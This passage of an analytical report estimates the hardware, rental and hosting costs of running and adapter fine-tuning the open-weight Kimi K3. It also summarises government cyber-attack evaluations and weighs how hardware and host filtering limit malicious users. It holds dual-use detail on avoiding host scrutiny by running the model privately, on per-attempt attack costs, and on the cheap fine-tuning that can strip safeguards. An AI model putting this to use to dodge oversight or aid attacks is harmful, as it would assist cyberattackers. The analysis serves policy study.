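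These figures are a little optimistic because they assume that every parameter takes 4 bits. In the released file, generating each token requires reading only 26 GB for the 16 chosen experts, but about 111 GB for the parts that run for every token, because Moonshot kept those parts at 16 bits. The total of 137 GB lowers the maximum speed at 500 GB a second to under 4 tokens a second. Compressing the always-used parts to 4 bits could bring it back to about 10 tokens a second, but Moonshot presumably had a reason to keep them at 16.

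GPU memory is much faster. NVIDIA (2025) lists the DGX B300's total memory bandwidth as 64 TB a second, which limits it to about 470 tokens a second. Real systems run much slower than these limits. vLLM measured 118 tokens a second for one user on 16 GB300s, which have twice that bandwidth and a limit of about 930. Much of the time not spent reading memory is spent moving data between GPUs and starting thousands of small operations.

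vLLM then raised the speed to 370 tokens a second with speculative decoding. A small draft model guesses the next seven tokens, and K3 checks all the guesses in one pass, keeping those that match what it would have produced. One reading of the always-used weights can then yield several tokens. K3 advanced about 4.7 tokens per pass on coding and similarly predictable tasks, but only 2.6 on creative writing.

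The 16 H200s generated 16.8 tokens a second for one request. This is above the threshold of ten for useful speed, but under 5 percent of the 370 that vLLM reached with speculative decoding on newer GPUs. With 54 simultaneous requests, the total rose to 147 tokens a second, but each request got fewer than three. The person who ran the test attributed the low speeds to the H200's lack of circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, which forces it to convert the weights as it runs.

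### Compressing below 4 bits

Quantization reduces the memory a model needs and the amount of data the processors have to read. The startup Unsloth publishes compressed versions of many open-weight models, and its *Kimi K3 - How to Run Locally* gives sizes and a measure of quality for K3. The memory figures come from Faizee's *Kimi K3 GGUF*.

| Version of K3 | File size | Average bits per parameter | Minimum memory | Top-1 accuracy |
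|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 1,561 GB | 4.5 | 1.6 TB | Reference |
| "2-bit" | 861 GB | 2.5 | 880 GB | About 90% |
| "1-bit" | 594 GB | 1.7 | 610 GB | About 78.9% |

The names understate the number of bits because Unsloth stores the more important layers at higher precision. Top-1 accuracy here appears to be the share of positions at which the compressed model and the original rank the same token first. A score of 78.9 percent would then mean that they differ at about a fifth of positions, though many of those differences will be between equally good words rather than errors. But a model that reasons for thousands of tokens has many chances to go wrong, and this measure doesn't show how many tasks it would fail.

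In Unsloth's *1-bit Kimi K3 vs Claude Opus 5 vs GPT 5.6*, the smallest version of Kimi K3 ran at 36 tokens a second on four B200s, which would cost about $180,000 at the price implied by imec. Unsloth gave it and three other models the same prompt, for an animation of an aquarium that cracks and bursts, and was pleased with the result, but one prompt is very weak evidence about quality. The speed is more informative, because it shows that a reduced K3 can run comfortably above the useful-speed threshold on hardware that costs about a third as much as the full model's.

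Earlier Kimi models had more room for compression. Kimi K2, from 2025, took up 1.09 TB for a trillion parameters, or about 8 bits each, and Unsloth's *Kimi K2* describes a 245 GB version, which is 80 percent smaller. Moonshot released K2.5, which has the same number of parameters, at about 4 bits each. Unsloth's *Kimi K2.5* gives 600 GB for the original and 240 GB for the compressed version. This saving is only 60 percent because Moonshot had already done much of the compression before release.

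K3's remaining bits are also harder to remove without damage. Rounding 16-bit weights to 4 bits usually does little damage because a model doesn't need most of that precision. But Moonshot AI used quantization-aware training on K3 from the first stage of fine-tuning onwards. This method rounds the weights during training as they will be rounded in use, so the model learns to work well despite the rounding. The download is therefore not a rounded copy of a more precise 16-bit model, and any further compression discards information that the model learned to use. As a sign of this, Unsloth's *Kimi K2.6* lists a lossless version of that model that is only 10 GB larger than the 4-bit one.

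A model that fits in memory can still run slowly. Unsloth's *Run Kimi 2.6 Guide!* advertises more than 40 tokens a second on machines with 350 GB of memory. At that level of compression, K2.6's 32 billion active parameters take about 11 GB, so reading them 40 times a second requires memory bandwidth of at least 440 GB a second. Some GPUs and high-end Macs can do that, but an ordinary desktop computer can't.

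### Ordinary memory, disks and linked desktops

Owners of smaller machines can keep part of the model outside the GPU, which is called offloading. This works well for a mixture of experts because the GPU can hold the parts that run for every token, while the much larger collection of experts sits in the computer's ordinary memory, which is slower but cheaper. Unsloth estimated about 5 tokens a second for the compressed Kimi K2 on a computer with one 24 GB GPU and 256 GB of ordinary memory.

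A single H200 can hold the 111 GB of K3's weights that are used for every token, and could read them in about 23 milliseconds at its rated 4.8 TB a second. If the experts were in server memory at 500 GB a second, reading the 26 GB of them that each token needs would take another 52 milliseconds. That limits the speed to about 13 tokens a second. Real programs rarely get close to such a limit, so this machine would probably generate fewer than ten, but it would run K3 without further compression, using one $40,000 GPU and a server with more than 1.5 TB of memory.

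NVIDIA also sells a desk-side computer, the DGX Station, with 748 GB of memory. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA DGX Station Upgraded With GB300 Blackwell Ultra Desktop Superchip*, 252 GB of that is fast GPU memory with a bandwidth of 7.1 TB a second. The 594 GB version of K3 fits on this machine, but more than half of it would have to be in the slower memory.

When a model is too large even for ordinary memory, a program can read the experts for each token from disk. *13 posts tagged “kimi”* (Willison, 2026) collects several demonstrations from March. One person ran Kimi K2.5 on a laptop with 96 GB of memory, and another, Daniel Isaac, ran it at about 1.7 tokens a second on a 128 GB M4 Max. A 397-billion-parameter Qwen model ran on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens a second.

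At 4 bits, K2.5 needs about 16 GB per token, so by the speed formula, Isaac's 1.7 tokens a second would require reading 27 GB a second. That is several times what a laptop's disk can deliver, so most of the weights for each token must already have been in memory, or Isaac must have compressed them further. K3 needs at least three times as much data per token, so the same laptop would probably manage half a token a second at best. Faizee mentions a laptop with 64 GB of memory that runs K3 from a 2 TB disk. People with a few thousand dollars can therefore run these models privately, but slowly.

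Linking several desktop computers is another way to get enough memory. Awni Hannun, a developer of Apple's machine-learning software, ran K2 Thinking at 15 tokens a second on two Mac Studios, Willison reported. Each had 512 GB of memory and cost about $10,000. The first held the early layers and the second the later ones, so only a small amount of data passed between them for each token. Because the machines work one at a time, adding the second doubles the memory but doesn't increase the speed for a single user.

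K3 as released would need four such machines, which would cost $40,000. Each machine reads about 800 GB a second, and generating a token requires reading 137 GB, so K3 could generate at most about 6 tokens a second. Hannun's pair of machines reached roughly a third of its theoretical maximum speed. At the same efficiency, K3 would generate about 2 tokens a second, or 5 if every weight took 4 bits.

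Cheaper machines work less well. ifanr's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026) calculated that holding K3's weights would take at least 25 Mac minis with 64 GB each, before allowing for the operating system or cache, and that the links between them would be slow. The article adds that most people who ran DeepSeek's R1 at home in 2025 were using small models derived from it, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, rather than the full 671-billion-parameter model. Moonshot released no small versions of K3.

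### How long a large job takes

Suppose an actor wants an AI agent to attempt a thousand tasks and write 100,000 tokens on each, or 100 million altogether.

| Speed | Example | Time for 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 tokens a second | K2.5 on a 128 GB laptop | 680 days |
| 10 | The useful-speed threshold | 116 days |
| 16.8 | K3 on 16 H200s, one request | 69 days |
| 118 | K3 on 16 GB300s, one request | 10 days |
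| 147 | K3 on 16 H200s, 54 requests | 8 days |

An actor can use the extra capacity in the last row only if it has many tasks that can run at the same time. An actor with one long chain of work, where each step depends on the one before, can't use it.

Token totals for agents can make a job look slower than it is, because most of the tokens are input. An agent repeatedly sends the model its instructions, files and earlier steps, and the model writes comparatively little. The processors can handle thousands of input tokens at once because all of them are available in advance. As Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* explains, input processing is then usually limited by arithmetic speed rather than memory bandwidth.

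The gain from batching input is greatest on slow machines. A batch of 8,192 input tokens will need nearly every expert, so a computer that keeps K3 on a 10 GB-a-second disk has to read the whole 1.4 TB once, which takes 140 seconds. It therefore processes about 58 input tokens a second, if the processor can keep up, compared with 0.2 tokens a second when generating output.

Much of the input also needs no processing, because its results are still cached from the previous step. Umans measured 89.7 percent reuse on recorded agent traffic, Moonshot reports more than 90 percent for coding on its own service, and imec gives up to 98 percent. If only 1 million of the 100 million tokens were output, the laptop could generate them in a week, but it would still have to process several million tokens of new input and have room for the cache.

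### imec's test on coding tasks

imec tested what self-hosted machines can do in practice. Its team took 64 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of long software-engineering problems, and ran them about 100 times on different hardware and with different numbers of agents working at once. For each machine they chose a leading open-weight model that fitted its memory. The prices below are the ones implied by imec's costs.

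| Hardware | Approximate price | Model | Tasks solved | Comfortable number of simultaneous sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark, a small desktop machine | Not given | Qwen3.6, 35 billion parameters | 37.1% (both Qwen set-ups) | 1, slowly |
| 1 H200 | $40,000 | Qwen3.6, 35 billion parameters | 37.1% (both Qwen set-ups) | 32 |
| 4 H200 | $160,000 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.9% | 32 |
| 8 B200 | $360,000 | GLM-5.2 | 63.3% | Fewer than 8 |

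Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model, solved 62.5 percent of the 64 tasks. It was level with GLM-5.2, with a difference of about half a task. The Qwen and DeepSeek models differed by only three tasks, which could also be chance. The gap of more than 20 points between GLM-5.2 and the models on cheaper hardware is much stronger evidence of a real difference. In mid-2026, an actor who wanted the abilities of a leading closed model on a private machine needed the $360,000 node.

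Even that node supported only a small team of agents. With eight simultaneous sessions, GLM-5.2 took three times as long per task as Claude did through Anthropic's service. The node's total output levelled off at about 175 tokens a second with 16 sessions, or about 11 per session. imec suspects that speculative decoding, which helps a single user, slowed the machine down under load. It expects that tuning the software could sometimes double a machine's capacity. K3 came out too late for the test, and it wouldn't have fitted on any of these machines without further compression.

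Running all 64 tasks on the B200 node cost $13.84 if the machine was busy around the clock for five years, and $46.12 if it was busy 30 percent of the time. These figures leave out power and maintenance. The same work cost $92 through a hosted GLM-5.2 service, so the node has to be busy at least 15 percent of the time to be cheaper. For the DeepSeek model, whose hosted price is much lower, it has to be busy at least 89 percent of the time. Company systems for internal developers average 15 to 22 percent, according to data that imec cites. imec concludes that cost alone is seldom a good reason to buy GPUs, and that control and privacy are better reasons.

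## Renting hardware and buying hosted access

A machine that holds Kimi K3 at full quality costs at least half a million dollars to buy, but dozens of companies rent out the same GPUs by the hour. The bill is a simple product:

cost = number of GPUs × price per GPU-hour × hours

Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the prices that 75 providers post on their websites. In November, H200 prices ranged from $2.09 an hour at Beam to $13.78 at Microsoft Azure. The table below gives the index's medians and the prices of two large providers, AWS (Amazon's cloud division) and CoreWeave (a cloud company that specialises in GPUs). AWS sells reservations for a fixed period. Its rates, listed in *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, date from July, and AWS was due to revise them in October. CoreWeave also sells "spot" capacity, which is cheaper because the provider can interrupt it.

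| Price per GPU-hour | H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median on-demand price, November | $4.61 | $7.99 | $9.32 |
| AWS reservation | $5.97 to $6.87 | $12.36 | $14.04 |
| CoreWeave, on demand | $8.14 | $14.38 | $18.80 |
| CoreWeave, spot | $2.96 | $5.01 | $5.40 |

Three rentals cover most of what an actor might want: a day on the smallest cluster that holds K3, a week on 64 GPUs, and a year on that same smallest cluster. The AWS column uses AWS's lower H200 rate.

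| Case | At the median price | AWS | CoreWeave, on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B300s for a day | $1,790 | $2,700 | $3,610 |
| 16 H200s for a day | $1,770 | $2,290 | $3,130 |
| 16 B200s for a day | $3,070 | $4,740 | $5,520 |
| 64 H200s for a week | $49,600 | $64,200 | $87,500 |
| 64 B200s for a week | $85,900 | $132,800 | $154,600 |
| 64 B300s for a week | $100,200 | $151,000 | $202,100 |
| 8 B300s for a year | $653,000 | $984,000 | $1,318,000 |
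| 16 H200s for a year | $646,000 | $837,000 | $1,141,000 |

At the median prices, a B300 node costs almost the same as two H200 nodes. The B300s are the better choice because they are much faster. B200s are poor value for K3, since one node has slightly less memory than the model needs and the customer has to rent two.

An actor that needs a B300 node for a whole year would do better to reserve it than to pay the on-demand price. Sarı's median price for reserved B300s is $5.02 per GPU-hour, or about $352,000 a year for an eight-GPU node. At the on-demand median, rent would reach $540,000, roughly the purchase price of the node, in about ten months.

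A customer who accepts a compressed model pays far less. Lambda's *AI cloud pricing* lists four B200s at a total of $27 an hour, and Unsloth ran its smallest version of K3 on four B200s at 36 tokens a second. A customer can therefore run K3 privately for an afternoon, at a useful speed but reduced quality, for a little over $100.

### Minimum commitments and the shortage

Some companies won't rent a large cluster for a day. Lambda offers single machines of up to eight GPUs within minutes, on a first-come basis, but rents clusters of 16 or more B200s for at least two weeks. The smallest such cluster costs $53,000 for two weeks, at $9.86 per GPU-hour. A customer who wanted 64 B200s for one week would have to pay $201,000 for two weeks.

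AWS is more flexible. Its reservations start at one day, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*, and can last up to six months, as AWS (2026) announced in June. AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* states that a block can contain up to 64 machines and start in as little as 30 minutes if capacity is free. The customer pays in full when booking and can't cancel, so the minimum commitment for a single B300 node is one day's rental, around $2,700.

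Prices have risen quickly. ITPro reported that AWS raised the rate for one type of eight-GPU H200 machine from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour in January. AWS raised prices by about 20 percent again on 1 July, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026). The same machine now costs $47.76 an hour. CoreWeave's prices for newer chips rose more steeply. Its *Instance Pricing* listed a B200 node at $68.80 an hour in December 2025 and $115.04 a year later.

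The cause was a shortage. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing three- to fourfold. In April, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described clusters as very hard to rent. On 5 November, Sarı could confirm availability for only 10 percent of B300 listings and 15 percent of B200 listings. These are shares of listings, not machines, and many providers don't show their stock, so the true shares may be higher.

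The shortage may already be easing. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. If that lasts, the rental bills above will fall. In any case, a shortage hurts a company that needs a thousand GPUs for a year more than someone who needs eight for a weekend and can wait until they are available.

### Who checks the customer

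A GPU rental company can check who is paying, but it usually doesn't see what the customer runs. Providers check large orders more closely than small ones. For example, Lambda offers single machines through a self-service page, but anyone who wants a cluster has to talk to its sales team.

The law adds some identity checks. American companies may not do business with people or firms on US sanctions lists, so a provider needs at least a customer's name to check against those lists. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models that could assist cyberattacks. The rule would not cover domestic customers, and its reporting requirement would apply to training a model, not to running one that someone else has already trained.

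In November, the chipmaker NVIDIA also imposed a 51 percent non-Chinese quota on partners that rent out its GPUs overseas, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). This presumably means that Chinese customers may use less than half of a partner's capacity. To comply, a partner has to find out where its customers come from. But the quota is aimed at large-scale use by Chinese companies, and one node is too small a share of a partner's capacity for the quota to prevent anyone from renting it.

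None of this prevents a person with a clean record and $2,000 from running K3 for a day. But it does leave evidence that investigators could use later, which a person might avoid by buying second-hand hardware for cash.

### Hosted access

Analysts expect few users to run K3 on their own infrastructure because of the computing cost, Outlook Business reported. Users can instead send requests to a company that already runs the model, such as Moonshot or Doubleword. NVIDIA offers it as a trial service. Moonshot has also sought revenue-sharing deals with large American cloud providers and has reportedly signed some with smaller ones.

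Moonshot's own service, Kimi, charges three prices per million tokens:

- $3 for input
- $0.30 for cached input, which the service has processed before and kept the results of
- $15 for output

Doubleword charges the same $3 and $15 for immediate answers, but half as much if the customer can wait up to 24 hours.

What a job costs therefore depends on its mix of tokens. Suppose an agent's traffic is 99 percent input, and 90 percent of that input is cached, which is close to the reuse rates that Umans and Moonshot measured. A million tokens then cost:

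(0.891 × $0.30) + (0.099 × $3) + (0.01 × $15) ≈ $0.71

This "agent mix" is about 21 times cheaper per token than pure output. The sums below use both.

Hosts can filter the requests they receive, for example by using a second model to detect dangerous ones, but each host decides whether to do so. A closed model's developer sets the rules for everyone, though it may also let cloud partners sell access. If the model is open-weight, a customer refused by one host can try another, so the least careful host determines which requests are effectively allowed. That host can still be found and pressured, unlike someone running the model privately.

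### How K3's licence treats hosts

K3's licence gives Moonshot AI some control over who can host the model. The hosting terms apply to any "Model as a Service" business, meaning one that gives outsiders access to a model and real control over its inputs, parameters or training data. If such a business and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any twelve months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can use K3 commercially. Revenue unrelated to K3 counts towards the $20 million.

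Interconnected, a newsletter, called this threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud company that resells models already exceeds it. The requirement is also new. Under earlier Kimi licences, large services only had to display the model's name.

Several kinds of user need no agreement:

- a company that uses K3 internally, however large it is
- a company that builds K3 into one feature of a product, without giving customers open-ended access
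- a service that merely passes requests on to another host
- a small host with revenue below the threshold

The licence therefore hardly affects the number of actors who can run K3 privately. It mainly determines which large companies can sell access.

These contracts may also make hosted access easier for governments to restrict. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official cited by Interconnected, argued that downloading free weights might count as an exempt transfer of information, which US courts might not let the government forbid. An American host that signs a contract with Moonshot, however, is doing business with a Chinese company. The government could prohibit that by sanctioning Moonshot or by using a Commerce Department power to block technology transactions with foreign adversaries. Such a ban would first affect customers of American hosts, while people who already had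 the weights could keep running them.

### When private running is cheaper

To find the break-even volume, divide the daily cost of the machine by the hosted price per token. For a B300 node at the median price and K3's output price:

$1,790 a day ÷ $15 per million = 119 million output tokens a day

That is 1,380 tokens a second, day and night.

| Arrangement | Cost per day | Output tokens a day to break even | Tokens a second |
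|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B300s, on demand | $1,790 | 119 million | 1,380 |
| 16 H200s, on demand | $1,770 | 118 million | 1,370 |
| 8 B300s, reserved | $964 | 64 million | 740 |
| 8 B300s, bought for $540,000 and used for five years | $296 | 20 million | 230 |

The last row leaves out electricity, cooling and repairs.

A single user can't reach the on-demand figures. The fastest single-user speed that vLLM reported for K3 was 370 tokens a second, or 32 million tokens a day, on 16 newer GPUs. To break even on a rented B300 node, an actor would need enough work to keep many conversations running at once.

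H200s are further from matching the hosted price. The 16 H200s in the early test produced 147 tokens a second with 54 requests in progress. At $74 an hour, that is $139 per million output tokens, nine times the hosted price. This overstates the gap somewhat, because a host also charges for input. With the agent mix, each million output tokens come with 99 million input tokens, and a host would charge about $71 for all of them. Renting would still cost roughly twice as much, even if the GPUs could process all that input without slowing down.

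The hosted price is so low because hosts serve hundreds of customers from the same machines, as the earlier figures for NVIDIA's 72-GPU rack showed. imec found a much lower break-even point for GLM-5.2, at 15 percent use, but that was for a smaller model on a node the owner keeps for five years. Almost everyone who rents GPUs to run K3 would do so for privacy or control rather than to save money.

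The next table shows what a budget buys by each route, with the node at the median on-demand price.

| Budget | Hosted output tokens | Hosted tokens, agent mix | Time on 8 B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 7 million | 140 million | 80 minutes |
| $1,000 | 67 million | 1.4 billion | 13 hours |
| $10,000 | 670 million | 14 billion | 5.6 days |
| $100,000 | 6.7 billion | 140 billion | 8 weeks |
| $1 million | 67 billion | 1.4 trillion | 18 months |

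With $100,000, an actor could also rent 64 B300s for a week.

### What the tokens can do

A token count means little without some idea of what a model can achieve with that many tokens. The best public evidence is about cyberattacks. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 on a simulated attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the results.

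The exercise, called "The Last Ones", uses a corporate network of about 20 machines. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 finished once in ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, and reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for such work in June, reached step 11 on average, and the strongest American closed models reached step 28.5. The two best closed models finished in six and seven attempts out of ten. For these tests, the institutes switched off the outer safeguards that the public versions of the American models have.

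At list prices, an attempt that used all 100 million tokens would cost about $71 with the agent mix, and ten attempts would cost about $710. One attempt would cost $30 if every token were cached input and $1,500 if every token were output, but neither extreme is realistic.

The estimate of $710 per successful attack is very uncertain because it rests on one success in ten attempts. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from 0.3 to 45 percent, which puts the average cost of a success between $160 and nearly $30,000. The network was also much easier to attack than a real one. It had no defenders or security software, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had made sure that a route through existed. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it initial access and told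 it to attack.

A private user would pay more for the same attempt. On 16 H200s running one request, the million output tokens in the agent mix take 16.5 hours and cost about $1,220 in rent, or 17 times the hosted price, excluding the time to process input. Avoiding a host's scrutiny therefore adds perhaps a thousand dollars per attempt when attempts run one at a time. That would deter a curious teenager but would be unlikely to deter a criminal group that expects to steal more than that. Running all ten attempts at once would reduce the difference.

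K3 did worse at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Across 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice. The leading closed models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws.

That result no longer reflects what people can download. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August but delayed its weights by two weeks while selected security partners tested it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that, of the models Z.ai compared on the same exploit benchmark, only two closed American models scored higher. Epoch AI's research summary, *Open-weight models*, reports that by October GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000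 per release.

Epoch AI's $1,000 figure is a better guide to cost than the K3 figures because it is the price of a working exploit in real software, while the K3 figures are prices per attempt on a practice network. An exploit is only part of an attack, since the attacker must also get it to victims who haven't updated, in the days before the fix reaches them. Epoch AI separately estimated that the best open-weight models are six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability.

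GLM-5.3 also needs less hardware than K3. At 8 bits per parameter, its 753 billion parameters take up 753 GB, which fits on a single H200 node, which rents for about $37 an hour. A well-informed attacker wouldn't choose the largest open-weight model for this kind of task.

### Does hardware keep out malicious users?

Some commentators find K3's size reassuring. Park (2026), in *Kimi K3's Open Weights Are Live. The Proliferation Debate Just Got Concrete*, called the size "a natural filter" that limits the model to well-resourced actors, and described the effort of running the model as a form of governance. The strongest evidence for this view is the price of the hardware, since very few people can spend $540,000 on a machine. Anyone who buys 64 GPUs also has to house and power them.

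A group can rent a B300 node instead of buying one, for about $1,800 a day or $54,000 a month. Nearly all the jihadist plots in Zhang's figures cost less than $50,000, which would rent a node for about four weeks. Hosted access costs even less, but it works only if the host doesn't notice what the group is doing or doesn't object.

Semafor made the opposing case a week after K3's release. It argued that users can strip the guardrails from an open model, that trying to enforce bans would be futile, and that the sensible response is to prepare for a world where powerful models are free to download. The same article judged that Chinese open models couldn't yet do much damage. Epoch's Firefox result makes that judgment harder to defend, but it strengthens the argument for preparing.

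More actors can afford to run smaller models. GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Compressed to 4 bits each, they take up 160 GB and fit on two H200s, which rent for about $9 an hour. After the model's release, the security blog jyn.dev argued that cheap models capable of dangerous hacking were now available to anyone. Russian-language hacking forums were already discussing the older GLM-5.2 in June, a security consultant told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

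How much hardware limits access depends on how someone wants to use the model. Hosted access requires no special hardware, so the only barrier is the host's own checks. Running a model privately but slowly takes only a few thousand dollars of second-hand equipment. The hardware needed for useful speed excludes people who would have to buy it, but not those who can rent it for a day. Renters still need the skill to use it, a provider willing to accept them, and enough money to continue. A year of constant use costs at least $350,000 at the median prices, which excludes most individuals and small groups.

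Fine-tuning with adapters falls in between, because it takes more memory than running the model but doesn't have to take long. Park's argument is most convincing for training that adds new abilities. Renting even 64 B300s for 30 days costs $430,000 at the median on-demand price and usually involves a sales team, and a first attempt at such training often fails.

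## Fine-tuning the largest models and removing their safeguards

An actor with enough hardware to run Kimi K3 doesn't necessarily have enough to modify it. Adjusting every weight takes almost thirty times as much memory as storing the model. Training an adapter can take as little as a quarter more memory than storing the model, so adapters are the realistic option for almost everyone.

### Memory for full fine-tuning

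In each training step, a program calculates the gradient, which is how much a small change to each weight would affect the result, and then adjusts the weights. Most programs use an optimiser called Adam to make the adjustments. For every weight, Adam keeps two running averages, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, to keep its adjustments steady when individual gradients are noisy. Each adjustment is so small that rounding the weights to 16 bits would often erase it, so the program also keeps a 32-bit copy of them.

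Engineers can trim some of this. Feng and Bertoncini (2026), in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, describe how their company, Applied Compute, does it.

| Bytes per parameter | Standard set-up | Applied Compute's set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Working weights | 2 | 2 |
| Gradients | 2 | Handled in pieces |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 4 |
| Average of gradients | 4 | 2 |
| Average of squared gradients | 4 | 2 |
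| Total | 16 | 10, plus some gradients |
| Total for 2.8 trillion parameters | 44.8 TB | 28 TB |

The standard set-up would fill 318 H200s, which have 141 GB of memory each and would together cost almost $13 million at the price implied by imec's study. This count leaves no room for activations, the intermediate results the program must keep until it has computed the gradients, and these can be large. With about 100,000 tokens on each GPU, one simple calculation inside K3's experts took up more than 100 GB per GPU until Applied Compute rewrote it.

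A published recipe for a smaller model supports the 16-byte figure. *Finetune Kimi K2.5 VL in NeMo Automodel*, a page about NVIDIA's training software, uses 32 nodes of eight H100s for a model with a trillion parameters. Those GPUs have 20.5 TB of memory in total. If the recipe adjusts every weight, 16 bytes per parameter would use 16 TB, leaving 4.5 TB for activations.

Applied Compute needs fewer GPUs because it keeps only the 2-byte working weights permanently in GPU memory. It stores the other 8 bytes per parameter, or 22.4 TB, in the servers' ordinary memory. If each server had 2 TB of ordinary memory, twelve servers with 96 GPUs in total would be enough. Renting 96 B300s for a day costs about $21,000 at the median price. Feng and Bertoncini don't say how many GPUs they used, but they report that 50 training steps on a long coding task took less than a day. After those steps, K3 matched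 the performance that a model of about 300 billion parameters had needed several days of training to reach.

The work also takes unusual skill. K3's serving software multiplies certain weights together when it loads the model and reuses the products. During training the weights changed but the products didn't, which silently corrupted the model's output until Applied Compute's engineers found the cause. Someone without their experience might have concluded that the training didn't work. Customers can now avoid such problems by paying Applied Compute to run full fine-tuning of K3 for them.

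### How adapters reduce the memory

The optimiser needs gradients, averages and a precise copy only for the weights it will change. An adapter leaves the original weights frozen, so each original weight takes only the memory its storage format requires, which is 2 bytes at 16 bits or about 0.56 bytes in the format Moonshot released. Only the adapter's own parameters need the full 16 bytes each.

K3's dimensions show how many of those there are. It has 82,432 routed experts (896 in each of 92 layers), and each expert consists of three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), from the organisation behind the SGLang serving program, describes an adapter of rank 32, meaning that the thin matrices are 32 numbers wide. The experts in a layer share the thin matrices on the 3,584 side and have their own on the other. That makes:

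82,432 experts × 3 matrices × 32 × 3,072 ≈ 24 billion parameters

The adapter's parameters amount to 0.9 percent of the model. At 16 bytes per parameter, the adapter and its training state take up about 390 GB. The GPU counts in the table come from adding this to the size of the frozen weights and dividing by the memory of each GPU. They leave out activations and caches.

| Task | Memory | H200s | B300s |
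|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, standard set-up | 44.8 TB | 318 | 156 |
| Adapter, frozen weights at 16 bits | 6.0 TB | 43 | 21 |
| Adapter, frozen weights as released | 1.95 TB | 14 | 7 |
| Storing the model to run it | 1.56 TB | 12 | 6 |

One B300 node therefore has enough memory to train an adapter for K3, with about 350 GB left for activations. The program still has to store activations because it traces effects back through the frozen layers to reach the adapter. The remaining memory would probably limit training to short texts.

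The adapter would take up about 49 GB at 16 bits. Fireworks, which rents out model training, describes adapters as "only megabytes" in *Make Kimi K3 Yours*, but that must refer to adapters of much lower rank or ones that aren't applied to the experts.

Keeping the frozen weights at 4 bits takes extra work, because many training programs expect 16. For the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5, Fireworks stores the experts in a packed format, which cuts their memory roughly fourfold, and expands them to 16 bits as each calculation needs them. xyzlabs' *Orbit Claims Single-Node RL Post-Training for Trillion-Parameter AI Models* describes Orbit, free software that can train trillion-parameter models on one node of eight B200s. Full fine-tuning with a standard optimiser would need about ten times that node's memory, so Orbit must either freeze most of the weights or keep most of the training state elsewhere.

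### What adapter training costs

LMSYS trained its K3 adapter on 64 GB300 GPUs, far more than the minimum. It used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This requires one copy of the model to generate answers and another to be trained. LMSYS put both copies on the same GPUs and kept the one being trained at 16 bits, so its software had to keep moving data out of GPU memory to make room.

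After 12 hours and 60 training steps, K3 solved 23 of the 30 competition maths problems in AIME-2024, up from 13. The run took 768 GPU-hours, which would cost about $7,200 at the median B300 price. LMSYS cut off every answer at 4,096 tokens, far shorter than K3's normal reasoning, and marked solutions that ran past the limit as wrong. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning to write shorter solutions rather than from getting better at maths.

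Renting the training as a service is cheaper. Fireworks charges about $65 for a small K3 run of roughly 20 steps and 860,000 tokens, which takes 30 to 60 minutes. LMSYS's run generated at most 15.7 million tokens for training, which would have cost about $1,200 at the same rate per token. Fireworks offers K3 training only to customers who request access. It also rents out full fine-tuning of Kimi K2.5, with a waitlist. When Thinking Machines opened its competing service, Tinker, to everyone, the largest model on it was the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking.

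Customers of these services write the code that sets the task and the reward, and the service manages the GPUs. A competent programmer with $65 can therefore change how a very large model behaves. But the service holds the training data and could inspect it or close the account, much as a hosting company could with prompts. To avoid that, someone who wants to remove safeguards would need to rent GPUs and run the training software privately.

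Fine-tuning the largest models is harder than the prices suggest. The AI evaluation company Patronus AI had to extend an existing training program before it could train adapters on the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 at 4 bits. Patronus AI's *Getting GLM-5.2 NVFP4 Post-Training Off the Ground* attributes this to a "chain of gaps filled" by successive pieces of software. In a Hacker News thread posted by addiefoote8, a Workshop Labs staff member called the free software for training big models "surprisingly pretty abysmal". The company had made its own training code for Kimi K2 Thinking about 50 times faster on relatively small GPU set-ups. It delayed publishing the code by a week or two to check whether releasing it would make dangerous biology work much more accessible, which it did not expect.

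Once somebody publishes such code, other people need only enough skill to use it. LMSYS released K3 support in its training program on the day the weights came out, after working with engineers from Moonshot and NVIDIA. The number of people who can train an adapter for K3 therefore depends much more on how many can operate existing software than on how many could write it.

### Willingness and ability

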